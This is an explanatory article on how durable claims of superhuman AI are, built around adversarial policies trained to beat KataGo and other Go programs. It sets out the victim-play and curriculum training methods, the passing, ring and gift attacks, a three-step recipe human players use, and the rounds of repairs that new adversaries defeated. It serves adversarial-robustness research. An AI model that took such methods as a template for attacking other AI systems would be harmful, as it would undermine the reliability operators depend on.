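# How durable are claims that an AI system has surpassed human performance?

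## What does it mean to say a machine is better than people?

A superhuman claim is a statement that a system performs a named task better than a named group of people under stated conditions. Researchers, companies and journalists have made such claims about many tasks, including board games, video games, image recognition, reading, translation and medical diagnosis. Some claims have held up for years, while others weakened after closer study of the system or the people it was compared with.

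The board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones, shows the difficulty well. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and Go programs have grown stronger since, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, is stronger than AlphaGo, and a professional should expect to lose an ordinary game against it. Yet Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then playing on the Go server KGS by repeatedly using one trick, with no computer help during play. The scores are in *Human games*, a collection of game records from Pelrine's research team.

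The two facts do not conflict. They seem to because "stronger than any professional" leaves out most of what a superhuman claim needs.

### The four parts of a claim

A complete claim that a machine is better than people specifies the task, the people the machine was compared with, the conditions (time, tools and rules), and the opponents or inputs used to measure performance. Headlines tend to include only the task.

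*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists several possible meanings of "super-human performance": better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity put together. The word "amateur" is also imprecise. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, gives Pelrine's rank as 6 dan, which the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* equates with an international master in chess. The post warns that most of its readers could not do what Pelrine did.

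The conditions of a match can decide its result. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is accurate but omits the handicap: Shin had two stones on the board before KataGo made a move. He also had extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), which adds that people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, includes the handicap in its headline and reports that Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours. He won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The match therefore doesn't contradict the claim that KataGo beats every human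 on even terms. It suggests that KataGo's lead over Shin at this time limit is somewhere near two stones, though three games are too few to establish even that firmly.

When people judge whether a machine is better than humans, they most often forget to consider the sample of opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated KataGo's strength indirectly, because there was no match between KataGo and the world's best players to use. The estimate started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Games between programs then linked ELF OpenGo to KataGo through Elo ratings, which give each player one number and predict results from the gap between two players' numbers. With 512 visits (the number of positions the program's search examines before each move), KataGo's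 estimated rating was about 4500. The best human's rating was 3845, and a gap that size predicts that the program wins about 98 games in 100.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and that the whole chain assumes that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third by a predictable margin. The evidence is also limited because every player in the chain was trying to play good Go, and none had set out to find a weakness in KataGo.

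### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does against the opponents or on the inputs it usually meets, while worst-case performance is how well it does when these are chosen to make it fail. The estimate of 4500 describes the average case, and Pelrine's 14 wins are much closer to a measure of the worst case.

Handicap stones show roughly how far apart the two are. Shin took two stones from KataGo and won a close series. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won, in a game that *Human games* also records. On the usual arithmetic of handicaps, that makes Pelrine eleven stones stronger than Shin, the best player in the world, which nobody believes. The two players faced different versions of the program, some years apart, so the figure is only an illustration. Pelrine's result reveals a specific weakness in the program rather than its ordinary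 strength, which Shin's result measures.

One might have expected a Go program that was strong in one of the two kinds of performance to be strong in the other, because every opponent is trying to beat it. A program that wins nearly all its games has already withstood many attempts to defeat it. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly for this reason. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would be a bad sign for other systems.

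### Best response and exploitability

Game theory can put a number on the worst case. Fix the system's strategy, meaning its complete rule for choosing moves, and write it as $\pi$. The best response to $\pi$ is the strategy that scores highest against it. Exploitability is how much that best response gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v^{*}$$

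Here $\sigma$ is any strategy the opponent might adopt, $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average payoff to $\sigma$ in games against $\pi$, and $\max_{\sigma}$ selects the largest such payoff. The last term, $v^{*}$, is the payoff the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The formula applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same quantity from the system's side, as the amount by which the system falls short of the game's value against the opponent that does best against it. A strategy with zero exploitability never does worse on average than the game's value, whatever the opponent does. *Student of Games* (2021) describes such play as "perfect defence".

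In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. Perfect play is to choose each throw a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30% is not playing perfectly.

| The opponent always plays | The player wins | The player loses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |
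| Scissors | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |

The best response is to play paper every time. It earns 0.1 per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

Suppose that nine opponents in ten always play scissors and the tenth always plays paper. Against this field, the rock-heavy player averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08 per game. A perfectly balanced player averages zero against any field. A league table would therefore rank the rock-heavy player above the balanced one, which is correct for that league even though only the rock-heavy player can be exploited. This is why Timbers and colleagues warn that match results give only a relative ranking, which can change with the population of players.

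Timbers and colleagues found a much wider gap in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the card game. They trained an agent with a standard learning method, and it lost 0.72 per game to a program that plays almost perfectly. That result suggests a weak player with some skill. However, a best response could take 2.39 per game from the agent, slightly more than from a player who picked every action at random.

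Nobody can compute the best response in Go because the game has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Researchers can instead train an adversarial policy, a player built to beat one particular system (the victim) and not to play well in general. The victim's exploitability is at least as high as what the adversarial policy wins against it, and may be higher.

Exploitability alone can fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats either of them every time. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go program presumably has losing lines, and calling one exploitable tells us very little. It is more informative to ask how hard the weakness is to find and how much skill it takes to use. An exploit, in the sense that matters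 for a superhuman claim, is a repeatable way to make a system fail that does not require being better at the task in general.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock beats one who always plays scissors. The scissors player beats one who always plays paper, and the paper player beats the one who favours rock. Game theorists call such a cycle non-transitivity, and no single number per player can express it. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses the same game to illustrate the problem. If three players may choose only rock or scissors, whoever plays rock more often comes out ahead, so a ranking works. Once paper is allowed and each player favours a different throw, no ranking fits the results.

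*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The strategies in that cycle are poor ones that no human would play. The paper's hypothesis is that cycles are plentiful at middling levels of skill and become rarer towards the top, giving the game the shape of a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in real-world chess and found the same shape.

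Wang and colleagues found a cycle that includes KataGo, so we can't assume that cycles fade at the top and that the chain of ratings behind KataGo's 4500 is therefore safe. Their adversarial policy beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice on the team beat the adversarial policy in both of their recorded games. In the formal version of the spinning-top model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle has to fit inside one layer. KataGo and the novice would then belong to the same layer. That is absurd as a description of how the two usually play, and it suggests that the model fits the strategies people normally use better than the ones an attacker might look for.

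### Self-play and tree search

KataGo and similar systems learn by self-play, adjusting their neural networks after playing a very large number of games against copies of themselves. Gleave and colleagues explain that a beginner who met only world champions would learn little, whereas a copy is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises with the skill. Idealised versions of self-play converge on perfect play. Practical versions are not guaranteed to, and in a game with cycles they may keep switching strategies, learning paper to beat rock and then scissors to beat paper. Self-play can correct a weakness when a copy stumbles on it and exploits it, but a copy has the same blind spots as the original, and training does not penalise a mistake that neither side can exploit.

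Given a position, the network uses something like intuition to estimate how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each time, it follows moves from the current position, preferring those that have scored well so far and giving a bonus to moves that the network favours and the search has neglected. When it reaches a new position, it evaluates it and updates the average scores of the moves that led there. When the search reaches its limit on visits, the program generally plays the move it has explored most. During training, the network learns to imitate the results of the search, which makes the next search better. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo without search plays at the level of a weak professional, and found that its rating rises roughly with the logarithm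 of the number of visits, so each doubling improves it by about the same amount.

### How a claim fails, and what makes it durable

A claim that an AI system has surpassed human performance can fail because somebody finds an exploit, because the comparison with people was unfair, or because the test was narrower than the claim.

An exploit refutes the claim that a system beats all opponents, but not the claim that it beats ordinary ones. People who miss this distinction end up arguing about the word "superhuman". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program does not deserve the label if strong amateurs can reliably beat it. A commenter on the post objected that a machine had found the winning strategy, using perhaps 7 to 14% as much computing as went into KataGo, and that people had merely carried it out. The reply was that chess players study their rivals with computers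 all the time, and nobody credits the computer with the win. That seems right about who won, but it does not show that KataGo is weaker than people at Go as people usually play it.

An unfair comparison may not show whether machines or people are better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found many that favoured systems over people or made the two impossible to compare. It concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but that nobody could yet claim the reverse either. Comparisons can also be biased against the machine. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often treat human labels as the truth when they grade a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier is then marked wrong when it correctly labels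 something the human labeller got wrong.

An accurate score on a test that is too narrow can still lead to a wrong conclusion. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, did well on the bar exam for American lawyers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that this does not show it can practise law at a human level. The exam is a good guide to human candidates because people who pass it tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but a language model that passes may not have them.

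Here, a superhuman claim is durable if it survives opponents who have studied the system, a fresh measurement of the human baseline (the human score that the machine has to beat), and a modest change of conditions. Deciding which changes are modest takes some judgement. A slightly different clock or scoring rule is modest, but two free stones are not, because they give one side an advantage. Durability does not require an exploitability of zero, which would rule out every existing Go program. How hard opponents must have tried before a claim counts as tested is a difficult question of method. Narrower claims are easier to defend. The claim that nobody can beat KataGo is false, but the claim that KataGo beats any professional who plays ordinary Go on even terms has survived both Pelrine and Shin.

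## How did a weak player beat the strongest Go program?

The weak player was a program that Wang and colleagues trained solely to beat KataGo. It wins most of its games against KataGo, even at settings where KataGo plays far above human level, but it plays poorly against people. A version that played more than 2,300 games on KGS over a month ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. Pelrine's trick came from studying the weak program's games.

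### The rules that matter

One player places black stones and the other white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Living groups usually enclose two separate empty points, which players call eyes. To capture such a group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, but a player can place only one stone per turn. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and players often leave it on the board because both can see that it would be captured.

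A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count territory. Programs can't settle this by agreement, so Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board almost as it stands. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones, so a few dead stones left uncaptured can stop a large territory from scoring.

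### Why KataGo looked like a hard target

For years, many professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse their own games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of the weaknesses they later found. Self-play should also have removed weaknesses that were easy to exploit.

KataGo's developers had also fixed several known faults by hand. Go programs often misread ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, so KataGo has a separate module that works them out. Another routine counts liberties and feeds the numbers to the network. For one notoriously complicated opening, the developers added a large collection of variations to the training games. KataGo also uses search to catch the network's mistakes.

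KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, but it was much less clear whether anyone could find one without much computing. An attacker with enough hardware could always beat KataGo by training a better Go program or letting an existing one search for longer, but neither would reveal anything about KataGo in particular. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing the attack used. They also looked for a cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo but loses to someone KataGo would beat.

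### Training a player to beat one opponent

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, the attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they could not read its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They also assumed that KataGo would not change in response. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can attack it under roughly these conditions.

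In self-play, a program trains against a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary against a frozen KataGo, a method they called victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The search had to change for a similar reason. When a program searches ahead in self-play, it uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is itself. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The faster version of this method takes each reply straight from the network, as though KataGo did no searching of its own. A more faithful version runs KataGo's entire search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits, this multiplies the computation by 4,096, so the team mostly used the faster version.

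The adversary's network started with random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers against 40. Such a beginner loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn. The adversary used KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost. The team also arranged its opponents as a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network and moved on to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest network when that network played without search, the team gradually increased that network's visits. The longest curriculum had 28 stages and ended at 131,072 visits.

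### The passing trick

The first adversary this process produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo take nearly all the rest of the board, and leaves a few stones scattered in KataGo's area that a human player would regard as dead. KataGo, apparently well ahead, passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated that it had a better than 99.5% chance of winning, by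 an average of 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86.

Some people suspected that KataGo lost only because it followed human etiquette, since two humans would have agreed that it had won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make KataGo play in a more human way, and that no rule set was more common in its training than the one they used. That answers the objection that the test was unfair, but the trick still doesn't undermine the claim that KataGo beats people, because people don't score their games this way.

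The adversary also fails when KataGo uses a little search. Even when the adversary modelled that search faithfully, its win rate fell from 88% against 8 visits to 8% against 16, and by 32 visits it could not win. The paper estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. Without search, the fault was so easy to exploit that one earlier KataGo network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

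The team then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which was about as strong as the original in ordinary play. But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched program had to move, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

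### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo. The second adversary took far more compute to train, 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that went to running KataGo, because an opponent that searches deeply uses a lot of compute in each game. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, under 2% of KataGo's 57 million.

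The adversary developed its final method gradually. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from different points in training and saw no consistent plan in the early ones. About two-fifths of the way through, the adversary had learned to surround a large group with many single stones that KataGo could capture immediately, while the group ran out of liberties. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about halfway, the adversary concentrated on ring-shaped groups, and it began to beat the version with search consistently only near the end of training.

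| KataGo's version and search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Unpatched, 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Its wins against the unpatched KataGo show that the patch did not create the weakness.

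One game annotated by the team's expert shows how the attack works. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small, square group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges, and KataGo took the centre.

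At move 74 the adversary began to use its dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves it worked around the black stones in the top left, leading KataGo to build a group that formed a closed loop, with white stones both inside and outside it. KataGo could have saved the group at any time up to move 189, and it was so far ahead that doing so would have won the game easily. The expert thought that somebody who had played for only a few months might have found the necessary move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the group, although the game continued for another 109 moves.

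In a typical loss of this sort, KataGo's network predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game. Its confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture, long after KataGo could have prevented it. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring of stones.

The adversary tends to win or lose by a wide margin, because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go* publishes ten sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

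Wang and colleagues looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one it got its ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to, sometimes because its search modeled KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead and so did not treat the capture as urgent. KataGo broke out in the other six, though mostly with moves that a player protecting a large lead might have made anyway.

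### Would more search have saved KataGo?

The win rates in the table fall as KataGo searches more, so search helps KataGo, but it is hard to say how much. Fifty games is a small sample, and a score of 72% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%. The drop between 1 million and 10 million visits may be partly luck, but the drop from 97% is not.

The drop might occur only because the adversary's model of KataGo gets less accurate as KataGo searches more, without KataGo judging the rings any better. To test this, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then ran KataGo on those positions with different amounts of search. At the original 1,600 visits, it chose a losing or inconclusive move in all ten. It found a winning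 move in five at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000, so more search does improve its judgement.

But the adversary had improved as well. The team counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the capture. The average was 6.4 in games against victims with little search and 8.4 in games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The fully trained adversary was setting traps that took more moves to close, which makes them harder for a search to detect. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

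A billion visits is far more than any program uses in a real game. Even 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 when it beat four professionals. In practice, KataGo could not avoid the problem by searching more.

The adversary gained nothing from more than 600 visits and may even have got worse. More search should help a player that wins by reading further ahead than its opponent, but this one won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo.

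### Other programs and human players

To test whether the fault was specific to KataGo, Wang and colleagues played the same adversary, without further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another strong program that learned by self-play. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves.

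A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took these low figures as a sign that the problem was mostly KataGo's. One of the paper's authors replied that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of around 3245, enough for the world's top 250, but the adversary loses to weak amateurs. The commenter withdrew the objection. Wu added that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and that all three misjudged them badly. He expected that an adversary trained against any of these programs would beat it consistently. That seems likely, though the paper includes no such test.

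Pelrine's games are better evidence that the weakness is general, because a person can adapt the idea to a new opponent. The recipe is short:

1. Build a small group inside the opponent's area, with barely enough room to live, and let the program surround it.
2. Surround the surrounding stones, loosely, so that they can't connect to the rest of the board.
3. Fill in their liberties while the program plays elsewhere.

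The player also has to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine lost one of his 15 games on KGS because he didn't. According to *Human games*, the capture succeeded, but the bot still had enough points to win.

Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. KataGo was weaker at 100,000 visits than in the adversary's hardest test, which used a hundred times as many, but that setting is still hundreds of times what KataGo needs to surpass the best humans in ordinary play. Pelrine beat the KGS bot after giving it three handicap stones, then five, then nine. A professional who received nine stones would expect to beat any human or machine. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program.

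There is decent evidence that people beat the adversary, though this might seem the weakest step in the cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats people. The novice on the team won by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary, and by more than 250 points in each game against the passing one. The KGS rank also supports this. The adversary was predicting KataGo's moves even when it played against people, which must have hurt its play. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model of its human opponents would have changed the results, because the adversary does badly even against some other versions of KataGo. An adversary that easily beat the strongest network could struggle against a much weaker early one, apparently because the early network made so many needless defensive moves that some of them happened to save the ring.

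### A second attack, on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind were attacking a copy of AlphaZero, the company's program that had taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. They set out to approximate a best response to it and arrived at much the same method. Their attacker's search also used the victim's own network to choose the victim's replies, and the attacker trained for an eighth as many steps as AlphaZero had.

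The attacker played two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the network learned to evaluate positions. Each version used 800 simulations per move, roughly equivalent to 800 visits in KataGo's terminology. The second version won about 77% of its games against the first, but it was easier to exploit. The attacker won about 40% of its games against the second version and only 20% against the first.

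The attack became much more effective with a curriculum in which the attacker started against AlphaZero limited to one simulation and worked up to 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.

It is unclear whether this attack beat a superhuman player. The copy of AlphaZero belongs to DeepMind and has never played people or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues could only estimate its strength by comparing it with older programs. Their estimates ranged from the top 300 human players to slightly above Lee Sedol, depending on the comparison. Timbers and colleagues also report little about how their attacker won. Their experiment still makes it hard to dismiss the KataGo result as bad luck with one program, because a separate team had attacked a separately trained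 system and also won most of its games. KataGo provides stronger evidence that a plainly superhuman program can fail, because outsiders can download it and repeat the attack, and many have done so, including Wu.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The researchers changed their wording as their attack improved. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues called the toughest program they beat "near-superhuman". Their later paper has "superhuman" in its title and treats KataGo's strength in ordinary play as enough to justify the word. On this reading, a program can be superhuman and still lose to an amateur, which is what makes the paper interesting. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* was more sceptical about the label and took the flaws as a sign that such superiority can be fragile.

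*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and rejects the label "superhuman". Its original title called Go "unsolved". The author changed the title but kept the argument after readers pointed out that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, and Go's never has been.

The hardest objection to that argument is that the player had a computer's help finding the winning strategy. Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, credits both. A commenter on the post imagined querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times until a computer found a way to beat him. The commenter thought it borderline at best to say that a person who then played those moves had beaten Carlsen.

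The post's author replied that nobody can memorise every line of play that such a computer might find. It would have to supply an idea that the player understood well enough to use in positions the computer had never shown them. Being good at chess is mostly learning ideas and applying them. The author conceded that if two silly opening moves caused Carlsen to have a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess.

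The cyclic attack takes real skill to carry out, but it wins through an error that no player of KataGo's general strength would make, and the program that discovered it can barely play Go. The post's author doubted that the chess player Magnus Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit like this. That is probably right, but nobody can test it, because nobody can play a million games against Carlsen while keeping him from changing between games.

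Freezing also matters because KataGo could not learn from its defeats until its developers retrained it, which they began to do in December 2022. A human champion who lost a large ring of stones to an amateur would be wary of rings in the next game. Wang and colleagues note, in discussing KGS ratings, that people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot stays the same. Someone who wants to keep the word "superhuman" can fairly say that the contest between Pelrine and KataGo was uneven in this respect, but this is how people actually use such programs.

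## Could the Go programs be repaired?

David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Researchers then trained a new adversary that beat the repaired program. In published tests, new adversaries have generally beaten later repairs too, although most of the newer attacks needed more computation to train or win less often when KataGo searches deeply.

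### Practice from ring positions

Adversarial training means training a system on the attacks that defeat it. Rings seldom come up when KataGo plays itself, so Wu created a set of positions based on the cyclic adversary's games and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. KataGo then played both sides of a fight over a ring, and its network learned from the result which side had really been winning. When Go players online found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share of games started from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

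*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, though the adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to collapse. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by training the finished network further against a repaired KataGo network from May 2023. The new version won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, about half the 97% that the original had won against the unrepaired program at that setting. The repair helped, but a program that loses nearly half its games to a fine-tuned version of a novice-level player is still easy to exploit. *Adversarial policies in Go* contrasts this with the passing trick, which the researchers had stopped with a single hand-written rule.

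Tseng and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original attack, later tested three defences. They attacked each one with newly trained adversaries, using the same method as before.

### More hand-written positions

The first defence was Wu's continued training of KataGo on ring positions. By December 2023, KataGo's strongest network had received a year of this training, more than three times as much as the May 2023 network.

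The researchers hoped to find a weakness that did not involve rings, so they took an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December network. It learned what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. They estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

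The gift attack relies on positional superko, a rule that no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo makes a gift of two stones by adding one beside another of its own. The adversary captures both by placing one stone. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the position before the gift. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. Even without the rule, the exchange would gain KataGo nothing.

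The input to KataGo's network includes the moves that superko forbids, but the network seems to ignore them in these positions. Wu reported in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, that the network's predictions stayed the same whichever superko rule was in force. His best guess was that the network had learned to treat the shape as harmless, because similar shapes appear fairly often in real games and the rule almost never matters. Older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions, which suggests that training on rings did not create the fault. The fault is only two or three moves deep, so search catches it more easily than it catches a ring, and the attack loses most of its effectiveness above about 1,000 visits.

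KataGo also remained vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The team fine-tuned the cyclic adversary against a series of KataGo networks up to December 2023. The fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. The team then trained one more cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat, and the adversary's win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

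### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Somebody has to notice an attack before anyone can write out positions from it. The second defence automated this work by training KataGo and an adversary in turn, starting with the unrepaired KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. Once its results against the adversary levelled off, the team froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it.

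With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat earlier adversaries. It seldom reached 100%, even though the adversary plays poor Go. The training weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from but still far stronger than any human.

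The ninth adversary was trained against the final defender, which was not then trained to counter it. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues put its training compute at 26% of the defender's, but that figure includes every earlier adversary in the line. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the defender's compute.

To imitate an outside attacker who had not seen the earlier rounds, the team took the early adversary that had led to the gift attack and trained it directly against the final defender. It rediscovered rings independently. The rings in its attack contain bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays in one of the two spaces between the pairs, the player can connect through the other. The adversary surrounds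 the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute. At 256 visits, it was winning over 60% after 500 GPU-days, so it learned to beat the defended program at that setting sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one. But at 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. Another new adversary, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

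The two low scores are the best evidence that the nine rounds helped. But the ninth adversary beat the defender at 65,536 visits with a different ring, so the scores don't show that the defender is safe when it searches deeply. The new adversaries also may not have reached their limit, since the original one learned to beat deep search only late in its training.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so most of their layers processed each point using information from the points around it. Information about a large ring has to pass through many such layers. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which might fail on large groups. In a transformer, each part of the board can use information from every other part within one layer.

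Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, to play Go entirely by self-play. They estimated its rating at 3974 when it used 65,536 visits, slightly above the highest rating any human had reached. The transformer reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a notorious opening that KataGo's developers had once needed to add to their program's training games by hand.

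Before fine-tuning, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuned adversary also did well against a convolutional network trained for comparison, so it was not relying on a weakness specific to transformers. The transformer evaluated a ring incorrectly even on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a much shorter distance to travel.

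Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. The team acknowledges that a much deeper transformer might do better. The experiment changed only the type of network and did not train the transformer from ring positions, so it does not show how well the two repairs would work together.

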